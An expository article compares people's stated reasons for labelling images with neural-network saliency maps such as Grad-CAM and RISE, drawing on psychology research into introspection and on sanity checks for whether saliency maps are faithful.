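# Human verbal explanations and model saliency maps as evidence of how images are classified

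## What a stated reason and a saliency map each record

Image classification is the task of giving a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "airplane", "cat" or "deer". To learn how a person chose a label, researchers ask the person to explain in words. To learn how an artificial neural network produced one, they compute a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks the parts of the picture on which the network's output depended. Psychologists and computer scientists have begun to compare these explanations with heatmaps to find out whether people and networks classify pictures in the same way.

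In *Visual Categorization Across Minds and Models*, Kabgere (2025) collected people's stated reasons and a model's saliency maps for the same images. A participant labelled a 32-by-32-pixel photograph "airplane" and explained, "Looks like wings." A small network gave the same label with a probability of 0.77, and its saliency map was strongest on the wing and body edges.

A participant may name the wings and a heatmap may highlight them even if neither the participant nor the network recognised the airplane by its wings. The participant may have recognised the whole outline at a glance and then named a feature that every airplane has. The network may have responded to the contrast between a solid object and the sky, which also occurs along the edge of a wing. A second participant gave the same picture the same label but typed "Blue sky background" as the reason. The heatmap appears not to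 match that answer, although the network has not changed.

### Classifiers, strategies and explanations

A network that classifies images turns each picture into a list of numbers, one class score for every label it knows. The softmax function converts these scores $z$ into probabilities that add up to one,

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

and the label with the highest probability is the network's answer. Because the probabilities share a fixed total, the probability of "airplane" can rise merely because the score for "bird" has fallen. An explanation of the score and an explanation of the probability can therefore differ.

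Kabgere's network was a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are large wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Filters in the first layers respond to edges. Later layers use the earlier feature maps to detect textures and parts such as wheels or eyes. Training sets the numbers inside the filters, usually millions of them, and nobody can tell from those numbers why the network classified a particular photograph as an airplane. According to *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), vision transformers now dominate computer vision. These networks cut the picture into patches and exchange information between all of them. Most of the evidence on heatmaps still comes from convolutional networks.

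The strategy of a classifier, human or machine, is the information in an image that it uses to reach a label and how it uses that information. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) call these two components the "where" and the "how" in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*. Two classifiers can share the "where" but differ in the "how". For example, both may depend on a wing, but one may use its outline and the other its metallic texture.

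A stated reason is what a person says or types when asked why an image has a particular label or how they chose that label. A saliency map, also called an attribution map or heatmap, is an image-sized grid of scores for how much each region mattered to a network's output. Both are explanations of a decision, and either can be wrong.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper about language software, distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which people often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the decision, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines faithfulness more strictly for saliency maps, requiring a map to mark every region that substantially influences the output and no others.

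Suppose that a network detects cows by the grass around them. A faithful map would cover the grass and look mistaken to a person, who would find an unfaithful map of the cow more convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words in a text when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, yet the highlights are unrelated to how the system decides. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be part of a test of faithfulness. Agreement with "Looks like wings" therefore makes the airplane heatmap more plausible but no more faithful.

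They also advise asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful, because every explanation simplifies. The degree of faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers rely on indirect tests, whose results vary between tasks and models, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness "an open validation problem".

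The terms "plausible" and "faithful" also apply to people's stated reasons. "Looks like wings" is a very plausible reason for the label "airplane", but it is faithful only if wings, or something about them, led the participant to that label.

### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method behind Kabgere's heatmap. The method explains one class at a time and requires access to the inside of the network. It is usually applied to the last convolutional layer, where the filters respond to whole parts of objects and the feature maps keep the location information that later fully connected layers discard in many networks.

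Let $A^k$ be the $k$-th feature map at that layer, $A^k_{ij}$ its value at row $i$ and column $j$, and $y^c$ the score for class $c$ before the softmax. The method first computes the gradient $\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$, which is how fast the class score would rise if that one value rose slightly. It then averages the gradients over all $Z$ positions of the map, which gives the whole map a single weight:

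$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

A large positive weight means that more of this filter's pattern would raise the score for the class. Next the method multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results position by position, and replaces every negative sum with zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big).$$

The ReLU function keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The last step is to enlarge the grid to the size of the picture and colour it.

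Suppose one filter responds to wing edges and has weight 0.5 for "airplane", and another responds to fur and has weight −0.2. Where their feature maps have the values 4 and 1, the sum is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, and the spot lights up. Where the values are 0 and 3, the sum is −0.6, and the spot stays dark. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative sums because those regions probably belong to other classes in the picture, and without this step their maps sometimes spread beyond the class in question. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, their full method highlights the cat for "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer".

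The result is coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid had 14 by 14 cells. Kabgere used a ResNet-18 and removed the early steps that shrink the picture, but a standard ResNet-18 with that change would still end in a 4 by 4 grid for a 32-pixel image. If the heatmap came from that last layer, each cell covered a quarter of the picture's width, which is too coarse to support a description like "wing and body edges".

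Many methods derive from Grad-CAM. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 papers on this family and found that most of the methods differ in how they set the weights, which layer they take the maps from and how they evaluate the result. The family is also widely used in applied work. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* counted Grad-CAM in 36 of 76 uses of an explanation method. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) found maps of this family in 48 of 78 fetal ultrasound studies, but only 22 of the 78 reported a quantitative test of faithfulness.

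### RISE

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) studies a network using only its inputs and outputs. The method, Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, hides random parts of a picture thousands of times and records the class score that the network gives each partly hidden version. In the paper's experiments, this score was the probability of the class.

Write $I$ for the image, $f$ for the function that returns the class score, and $M$ for a random mask with the value 1 at pixels it keeps and 0 at pixels it blacks out. The importance of a pixel $\lambda$ is the score to expect when the mask keeps that pixel:

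$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big(f(I \odot M) \,\big|\, M(\lambda) = 1\big),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Nobody can try every possible mask, so the method draws $N$ of them and estimates

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}(M)\, N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda).$$

This saliency map is an average of the masks, each weighted by the model's score for the image under that mask, and corrected for how often the masks keep each pixel.

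This example uses a four-pixel image, with an airplane mostly in the top half, and four masks that each keep two pixels. The scores for "airplane" are invented.

| Mask | Pixels it keeps | Score for "airplane" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | top left, top right | 0.9 |
| 2 | bottom left, bottom right | 0.1 |
| 3 | top left, bottom left | 0.6 |
| 4 | top right, bottom right | 0.4 |

Every pixel survives in two of the four masks, so $\mathbb{E}(M)$ is ½ and the factor in front of the sum is 1 / (½ × 4) = ½. Masks 1 and 3 keep the top left pixel, which therefore gets ½ × (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.75. The top right pixel gets ½ × (0.9 + 0.4) = 0.65, the bottom left ½ × (0.1 + 0.6) = 0.35 and the bottom right ½ × (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.25. The finished map is:

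| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Bottom | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Each entry is the mean score over the masks that kept the pixel, which is also how *Explaining by Removing* (2020) interprets the formula. The bottom left pixel scores higher than its neighbour on the right only because it shared a mask with the top left. More masks would even out such coincidences, but unimportant pixels still wouldn't score zero. If masks keep or drop each pixel independently, a pixel that makes no difference gets the average score over all masks. A RISE map is therefore useful for comparing how much regions matter, but a single value means little on its own.

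For real pictures, Petsiuk and colleagues make each mask from a small grid of 7 by 7 cells. They keep each cell with probability one half, enlarge the grid smoothly to 224 by 224 pixels and shift it by a random amount. They use a grid because masking pixels individually would allow an enormous number of possible masks, and scattered changes to single pixels can make a network's output vary erratically. They used 4,000 masks per picture for one network and 8,000 for another.

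### Gradient-based and perturbation-based methods

Gradient-based methods such as Grad-CAM and perturbation-based methods such as RISE measure different things. A gradient measures how the network's output responds to a tiny change in the picture. Eshghi and colleagues write that gradients measure local sensitivity and not necessarily causal contribution. For example, if the wings have already raised the airplane score as high as it will go, changing them slightly has almost no effect and the gradient is close to zero, even though removing them would make the score fall sharply.

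Perturbation-based methods remove parts of an image and observe how the model's output changes. But a picture with holes in it is unlike anything in the training data, and the holes themselves can influence the classification. Petsiuk and colleagues mention that a model may classify an oval piece of a photograph on a plain canvas as a balloon. Perturbation methods also require more computation than gradient methods. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that a gradient method typically needs a single backward pass, whereas a perturbation method must run the network on many altered images.

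The choice of method matters even more for transformers. Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 methods on eight networks and found that a ranking of methods on convolutional networks does not reliably hold for transformers. Grad-CAM must be adapted for transformers so that the patches stand in for feature maps. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of published uses, points out that readers cannot reproduce a map if a paper leaves unclear which internal features it used or how it handled the patches. A network therefore has a separate saliency map of a picture for each method and setting, and some methods give maps that hardly depend on what the network has learned.

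### Outside measurement and self-report

A researcher produces a saliency map from outside the classifier by choosing the class, the layer or the masks, intervening on the network, and computing the map from the resulting numbers. The researcher can repeat this as often as necessary on an unchanged network. A stated reason comes from the same person who chose the label, who puts it into words for somebody who has asked.

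A person can't be tested the way RISE tests a network. Viewing eight thousand masked versions of one photograph would take many hours, and after a few the viewer would know what the picture showed. When Fel and colleagues tested people on partly hidden pictures, they showed each of their 199 participants only one masked version of each image, so their results show what a group of people needs to see, but not what any one participant used.

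The listener also affects how people word their explanations. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) draws on psychology to list uses of explanation, including teaching, blaming, justifying and persuading. Any of these aims can change the wording without changing how the person classified the image. For example, a participant who thinks the researcher wants a visible feature may name one. *Explanation strategies in humans versus current explainable artificial intelligence* (Qi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that people consider what the listener already knows and tend to explain why one thing happened instead of another. A saliency map makes such a contrast only if someone designs it to. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) finds no consensus on what the maps are for, and distinguishes the question "Why Husky?" from "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?"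 A person's explanation and a saliency map can therefore differ simply because they answer different questions.

Qi and colleagues tracked the eyes of 62 participants and found that they looked more widely across the pictures when explaining a classification than when making one. What a stated reason records therefore depends partly on the elicitation task, which is the instruction and procedure the researcher uses to obtain it. Kabgere asked participants to briefly explain their reasoning strategy. The same people might have used different words if asked to teach the category to a child.

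A saliency map mostly records location. A bright patch on a wing doesn't show whether the outline, colour or texture mattered. A verbal explanation names concepts but gives only a rough location. The participant who typed "Looks like wings" also gave "Shape" and "Familiarity" as strategies, and familiarity has no location in the image.

### Uses of the comparison

Saliency maps can reveal when a classifier is right for the wrong reasons. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied an older, non-neural image classifier that recognised horses with high accuracy. Its heatmaps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a tag naming their source. Removing the tag greatly lowered the classifier's score for "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed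 the answer from "car" to "horse". Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to cues unrelated to numbers.

A neural network tested on the same pictures did not use the tag, but it recognised some aeroplanes by the padding at the image border, which was mostly plain blue in aeroplane pictures. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) collects further cases of such shortcuts, including a classifier that identified wolves by the snow behind them and networks that predicted cancer from one laboratory's staining patterns.

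Human reasons can help check a saliency map. Hardly anyone would say that a picture shows a horse because of the small print in the corner, so a map that highlights areas far from anything people mention is a reason to suspect the network. The check is imprecise, though. People do give "blue sky background" as a reason, which is close to the network's blue padding. People can also share a network's bias. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and Grad-CAM showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, which came from an image search engine, 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. Adding female doctors and male nurses raised accuracy on a more balanced test from 82 to 90 percent. A person with the same stereotype might have pointed to the same hairstyles, in which case comparing their reasons with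 the map would not have revealed the bias.

Petsiuk and colleagues raise a related objection to judging maps by human markings. If a network recognises a car by the road beneath it, a correct map covers the road and so matches poorly with a box that people drew around the car. A mismatch can therefore come from the network's unusual strategy or from a bad map. In the horse case, cutting and pasting the tag settled the question.

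Vision scientists have a different interest in the comparison because they use networks as models of human and animal sight. For some years, as networks became more accurate at recognising objects, they also became better at predicting the activity of neurons in the visual system of monkeys. But Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that beyond about 70 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a large standard collection of labelled photographs, more accurate networks predicted the neurons less well.

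Fel and colleagues found a similar reversal when they compared 84 networks with human attention maps, which are grids like saliency maps but made from a person's gaze, pointing, clicks or marked regions. They used maps from an online game, ClickMe, in which players marked the parts of a picture they thought important for recognising it. The network closest to people agreed with the players 38 percent as much as groups of players agreed with one another. The most accurate network reached only 22 percent. The saliency maps were plain gradients with respect to the pixels, and another method might give other percentages. Still, the decline also appeared when Fel and colleagues tested people and networks on partly hidden pictures, and the monkey recordings do not involve saliency maps.

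ClickMe players could mark where the important features were but could not convey how they used them, such as whether a wing mattered for its outline or its colour. A stated reason could supply that information, if people know how they classified the picture.

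## Experiments on whether people can report how they classified

Researchers can check a person's account of a decision only if they know by other means what influenced it. The best-known experiments therefore studied simpler choices than how to label a picture. In these choices, the experimenter could vary or measure an influence, such as a product's position on a table.

### Causes that people do not mention

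Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one experiment, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs and then did a word association task. Some had learned the pair "ocean–moon", which was meant to make them more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight target words, learning a related pair raised the frequency of the target answer from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said things like "My mother uses Tide" or "I like the Tide box."

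In another study, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the interviewer suggested it.

People also made the opposite error and cited factors that had no effect. Students read an extract from a novel in which a baby drowns, and some copies lacked a passage about the baby's messy crib. The passage had no detectable effect on the emotional impact that students reported, but 86 percent of those who read it said it had increased the impact.

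Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their decisions by judging which causes would be plausible, rather than by remembering how they decided. If so, people who never made the decision should give the same explanations. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having participants read a job applicant's file in which the experimenters had varied five facts, including whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee during her interview. Participants rated the applicant and reported how each fact had affected their ratings. Observers who had not read the file guessed how such facts would affect a person's ratings. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

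| Rating | Participants' reports and the actual effects | Participants' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but so did the observers, whose guesses correlated 0.98 with the actual effects. On the other ratings, both groups were wrong in similar ways. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. The explanation "looks like wings" may be true, but it would probably fail this test because most people could guess it from the word "airplane" without seeing the photograph.

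The experiments have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson point out. They had looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. In the detergent study, about half of the students who gave a target word after learning the related pair would have given it anyway, so explanations such as "My mother uses Tide" may often have been correct. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (Adair and Spinner, 1981) calls the review of earlier research selective and argues that participants may have responded to cues about what the experimenter expected. It also objects to the comparison with observers. Two groups can give the same answer even if one relies on memory and the other on general knowledge.

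A later reply, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that the stocking study tested whether shoppers knew the causes of their decision, whereas introspection concerns the decision process itself. A shopper might know that she compared the pairs and settled on the last one without knowing that its position had swayed her. This argument may defend introspection, but it doesn't help much when comparing human reports with saliency maps. A saliency map is meant to show which parts of a picture affected the output, so the comparable human report is about causes.

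### Reasons for choices that people did not make

The detergent study shows that some students were wrong about their reasons, but not which ones. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to detect such errors in individuals. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

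Participants noticed the swap immediately in 46 of 354 trials, or 13 percent. The figure was no more than 26 percent when it included those who said afterwards that they had noticed something. Swaps between dissimilar faces were no easier to detect. Johansson and colleagues called this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness". Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) repeated the experiment with 80 people in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* and found a similar detection rate.

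Three raters who did not know which choices were real found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between reasons for real choices and reasons for swapped ones. Some participants justified their choice with a feature that only the face they were handed had, such as dark hair when they had picked the blonde woman. Others named a feature of the face they had originally chosen, such as a smile, while holding a photograph of a solemn woman.

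Johansson and colleagues suggest that explanations of real choices may also be mostly invented. The similarity between the two sets of explanations doesn't establish this, because true and invented accounts can sound alike. It does mean that a confident, detailed reason is no more likely to be faithful than a vague one. Some participants may also have come to prefer the face they were holding, in which case their reasons were true of the new preference. Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom found choice blindness for abstract patterns as well as faces, and participants often later remembered the swapped picture as the one they had chosen.

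A class label is harder to swap than a preference, because few people would accept "cat" for a picture they had just called an airplane. An experimenter could instead swap the picture for one of another airplane and see whether people cited details of the second picture to explain their label.

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the face experiment with 30 students and added a guided interview after one of the three swapped choices. While the photograph lay face down, the interviewer helped the student relive the moment of choosing. The interviewer asked how the student had proceeded ("what do you look at first?"), but never asked why the student had chosen that face and supplied no details of the faces. The student turned the photograph over after the interview. Students detected 80 percent of the swaps after an interview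 and 33 percent without one.

The guided accounts averaged 2,900 words, compared with 208 for the others, and described steps such as taking in the whole face and then zooming in on the mouth. But each interview lasted 17 to 45 minutes, and the interviewer knew about the swap. The interview also gave students time to rehearse their memory of the original face, whereas in the trials without an interview they received the wrong photograph within seconds. A good memory of the face is enough to detect a swap, so detecting one doesn't show that the mouth influenced the choice. An experimenter could test that by altering the mouth and repeating the choice with new participants.

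### Thinking aloud, recalling and explaining

Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied to Nisbett and Wilson in *Verbal Reports as Data* with a model of where reports come from. People can report only information they have attended to. That information enters short-term memory, which holds a few items and loses them within seconds if attention moves elsewhere. Some of it passes into long-term memory, and people can retrieve it later, though with gaps and errors.

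Arithmetic illustrates what the model predicts. A person who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head will probably hold the intermediate result 315 (7 times 45) in mind and can report it. The same person adds 3 and 4 without any intermediate result, so they cannot report how they got the answer.

Under this model, what people report depends heavily on the instruction they are given. Someone who thinks aloud voices what is already in short-term memory. Someone who recalls their thoughts immediately afterwards can still draw on much of the same information. But someone asked for an explanation may have to infer connections that they never made while doing the task.

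Ericsson and Simon found that in many of the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, experimenters had asked questions that participants could not answer from memory. One experimenter told participants that they had accepted more electric shock than average and asked, "Why do you suppose you did?" The participants had no memory of anyone else's behaviour, so they could only speculate.

The two sides also interpret a 1931 experiment differently. The psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and most soon thought of turning a cord into a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint. Nisbett and Wilson add that participants who had also seen a useless hint credited the useless one instead. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more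 than one step mentioned the hint, while those who did not mention it described a single sudden idea. On their model, a sudden idea leaves no intermediate steps to report. Both sides therefore accept that people fill gaps with plausible inferences, and they disagree mainly about how often those gaps occur.

Asking people to report their thinking can also change how they perform the task. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?*, pooled 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants, comparing people who spoke during a task with people who worked silently. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance (r = −0.03, where zero means no difference). Describing or explaining one's thoughts improved performance, and every procedure tended to make people slower. People who must justify each label while choosing it may therefore classify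 pictures differently than they would in silence. Even if thinking aloud does not reduce accuracy, a participant could still fail to mention the feature that determined the label.

Asking participants about a label after they have given it can affect how they label the next picture, though not the label already given. Ericsson and Simon warn that people may change how they work to have an answer ready. In a long series of pictures, participants might start looking for features they can name. Describing a face can also make people worse at recognising it later, an effect called verbal overshadowing. Ericsson (2002) attributes this effect to the kind of description that experimenters demand.

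### Reported and fitted weights

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, provide the best evidence that people can know how they decided. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. Morris and colleagues estimated the actual weights from the choices. In the simplest model, the value of an option is a weighted sum,

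$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the option's value on attribute $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight of that attribute. The fitting procedure looks for the weights that best predict which option the participant chose.

Accuracy was measured as the correlation between the weights each person reported and the weights fitted to their choices. Suppose there are only three attributes, and a participant's choices imply weights of 0.8 for size, 0.3 for the kitchen and 0 for traffic. If the participant reports 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the correlation is 0.97, even though two of the three reported weights are slightly off.

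The average correlations were 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. About half of the people in the home studies used a single attribute, which makes a perfect score easy. Without such people, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Morris and colleagues also fitted models of common shortcuts, because only 40 percent of participants used the full weighted sum. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone did, so they probably misjudged how much people knew about their own choices.

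Other participants looked at all of a person's choices and tried to work out the weights, with a cash reward for accuracy. They did worse than the person who had made the choices. The reports therefore passed Nisbett and Wilson's test, even though these observers had more information than the observers Nisbett and Wilson used.

These findings are compatible with the stocking study. A person may know how much size and traffic mattered and still not notice a preference for whichever option appears on the right. Morris and colleagues also listed the attributes in words for participants before each choice, whereas someone classifying a photograph of an airplane gets no such list.

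### Reported rules for visual categories

In a category-learning experiment, people sort pictures into groups and learn from feedback which answers are right. The method of fitted weights works here too if the pictures vary in a few measurable ways. Suppose that shapes differ in width $x_1$ and tilt $x_2$. A simple model of the probability that a person puts a shape in group A is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)}},$$

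where $b$ is a general preference for group A. If a participant says "the wide ones are A" but the fitted weight for tilt is as large as the weight for width (with both measured on comparable scales), the stated rule is incomplete. The fit is not a direct view of the strategy, though. A person who compares each shape with remembered examples may produce almost the same answers as one who weighs width and tilt.

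Even a very simple model can change the verdict on a stated rule. In an older experiment that Ericsson and Simon discuss, William Verplanck and Stuart Oskamp had people sort illustrated cards into two piles and state the rule they were following. When the experimenters rewarded correct sorting, people placed 71.8 percent of the cards correctly but stated a correct rule on only 48.4 percent of trials. They seemed to know more than they could say. Don Dulany and Daniel O'Connell pointed out that a guess has an even chance of being right. If people know the answer on a share $k$ of trials and guess on the rest, then

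$$k + \frac{1-k}{2} = 0.718,$$

which gives $k = 0.436$. People therefore knew the answer about as often as they stated a correct rule.

When the experimenters rewarded correct rules instead, people stated the right rule on 92.8 percent of trials but placed only 76.8 percent of the cards correctly. This gap arose because the wording of the rules was ambiguous for the pictures on the cards, and newcomers who received the rules made the same proportion of errors. In Dulany and O'Connell's own analysis, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. These participants were looking for a rule and announced each placement in advance, so what they said could guide what they did, whereas an explanation given after a label can't guide the choice of that label.

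In some other experiments in Ericsson and Simon's review, people used more to classify than they wrote down. In one, participants wrote out their rule and sorted a test series. A week later they sorted the series again using only the written rule, and people new to the experiment also used the rule to sort it. The two sorts made from the written rule resembled each other more than the participants' second sort resembled their first. Agreement was high in both comparisons, but the participants' first sort must have relied on something the rule left out. In another experiment, 20 to 25 percent of successful learners' descriptions were defective, usually because they were too broad, yet these learners could almost always draw two correct examples from memory.

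Ericsson and Simon suspect that such people had memorised examples instead of forming a rule. If so, an accurate reason would be "it looks like the ones I saw before", which doesn't refer to any part of the picture. Kabgere's participant who gave "Familiarity" as a strategy may have meant something similar.

People who have no rule to report may still give one if pressed. A boy in a study by Ragnar Rommetveit and Steinar Kvale had learned to tell from visual patterns whether he would win at a wheel of fortune. When the experimenters asked how winning and losing patterns differed, he said he didn't know. When they pressed him, he gave a description that contradicted the patterns. Requiring participants to fill in a text box may have the same effect.

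Faces and photographs have no short list of measurements that a model could weight. Researchers can instead mask parts of an image to find which regions affect a person's answers, then compare those regions with the features the person names. The Bubbles method, for example, masks everything except small random patches.

### Fast recognition

Naming a familiar object is close to the worst case for self-report. In Ericsson and Simon's model, directly recognising something may take only 50 to 100 milliseconds, and the intermediate stages never enter short-term memory. The person becomes aware of "airplane" but not of the edges or shapes that led to it, so thinking aloud doesn't help. Practice makes self-report even harder, because well-learned processes run without leaving intermediate results.

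Nisbett and Wilson took the same view of perception. They thought it would be "absurd" to ask people how much they had relied on converging lines when judging depth. They also observed that people usually seem stumped when asked how they perceived or remembered something, but answer fluently when asked why they like a person.

When people give reasons for labelling a picture, one likely source is the picture itself, if it is still on the screen. A participant who has already recognised an airplane can look again, find the wings and report them. This would fit Qi and colleagues' finding that people look more widely across a picture when they explain a label than when they choose it. The participant would give the same answer whether or not the wings contributed to the original recognition.

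People should give more informative reports about difficult pictures. A 32-by-32-pixel photograph can be so blurred that a person wonders whether it shows a bird or an airplane and searches for a tail. That search takes time and attention, so the person can remember it. There is still some reason for caution, since Ericsson and Simon conclude in their review that well-timed, specific questions usually produce informative reports, "although perhaps not always in the case of complex pictorial stimuli."

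Training might improve people's reports. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that their experiments did not rule out accurate reports from people who were coached and paid attention to a process as it happened. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* proposes training people to attend to their own decisions and testing whether the weights they report move closer to the weights fitted to their choices. If Ericsson and Simon are right about recognition, such training could help people report how they searched for a tail, but not what happened in the first tenth of a second.

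### What a typed reason can show

Most studies of image labels collect reasons in writing, which further filters what people report. Ericsson and Simon cite a creativity test in which written answers differed markedly from spoken ones in number and character, because people evaluated and censored their ideas as they wrote. A typed reason is likely to be shorter and tidier than a spoken one.

What the reason can show then depends on the instruction:

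| Elicitation task | What the answer can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Type your thoughts as you choose | What the person attended to before choosing | Recognition steps that never reached attention |
| Type what you remember thinking, straight after choosing | Recent thoughts, such as a label the person considered and rejected | Whether a remembered feature decided the label |
| Explain why the picture has this label | Which features the person regards as good evidence for the label | Whether those features led this person to it |
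| Describe your strategy after many pictures | The person's general view of how they did the task | How they classified any one picture |
| Rate a list of features | Relative importance, which a fitted model can check | The influence of anything missing from the list |

Participants told to explain the picture to a child have to give good evidence that suits a child. Kabgere's instruction to explain one's reasoning strategy calls for both an explanation and a general method. The answer "looks like wings" is therefore better evidence of what the participant thinks identifies an airplane than of how the participant recognised this one.

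Omissions are especially hard to interpret. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a protocol, or record of someone's thoughts, is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". If a heatmap highlights the sky and a participant mentions only the wings, the sky may still have influenced the participant's classification.

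## Tests of whether saliency maps show what the network used

If a heatmap for a picture of an airplane highlights the sky, either the network used the sky or the heatmap is wrong. Researchers have no correct map to compare it with, so they test maps indirectly. Some change the network and check whether the map changes too. Others change the picture and check whether the network's answer changes as they would expect from the map.

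### Randomising the network

An edge detector is a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed that its output closely resembles some saliency maps. The program uses no information about the network, so its outlines cannot explain the network's answer, even when they trace an object accurately.

Adebayo and colleagues computed saliency maps for a trained network, then replaced its learned weights with random numbers. They worked back from the layer nearest the output to the first layer, recomputing the map at each stage. Random weights destroy what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change. For example, if a network only computes $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, its gradient map is the pair $(w_1, w_2)$, so new weights give a new map.

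Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, but Guided Backprop maps hardly changed, even when every weight was random. Guided Backprop computes a gradient but discards negative values at each ReLU on the way back through the network, which produces crisp outlines. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backprop map, also failed the test.

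The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. This method adds up gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one, and its scores can be positive or negative. In a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline remained visible after several stages of randomisation. But the signs of the scores no longer matched, so the correlation between the original and new maps fell to about zero unless the researchers ignored the signs. Grad-CAM also did not pass on every measure. On SSIM, which compares local patterns in two images, its maps for a large ImageNet network stayed about as similar to the originals as Guided Backprop's did.

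In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a new network on pictures whose labels they had shuffled. The network reached over 95 percent accuracy on those pictures by memorising them, but could only guess on new ones. Guided Backprop still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten zero. A person would find that map sensible, although the network had learned nothing general about zeros.

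### Revisions to the randomisation check

A map can also stay the same because the image contains little else to highlight. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and a good map would highlight it in both cases. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed tasks without this problem. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted just the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for a random one.

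Guided Backprop can therefore respond to what a network has learned, although the evidence consists of example maps for unusual tasks. An ordinary photograph of an airplane has one main object, which makes it more like the digit than the espresso and baboon, so an outline of the airplane still reveals little about the network.

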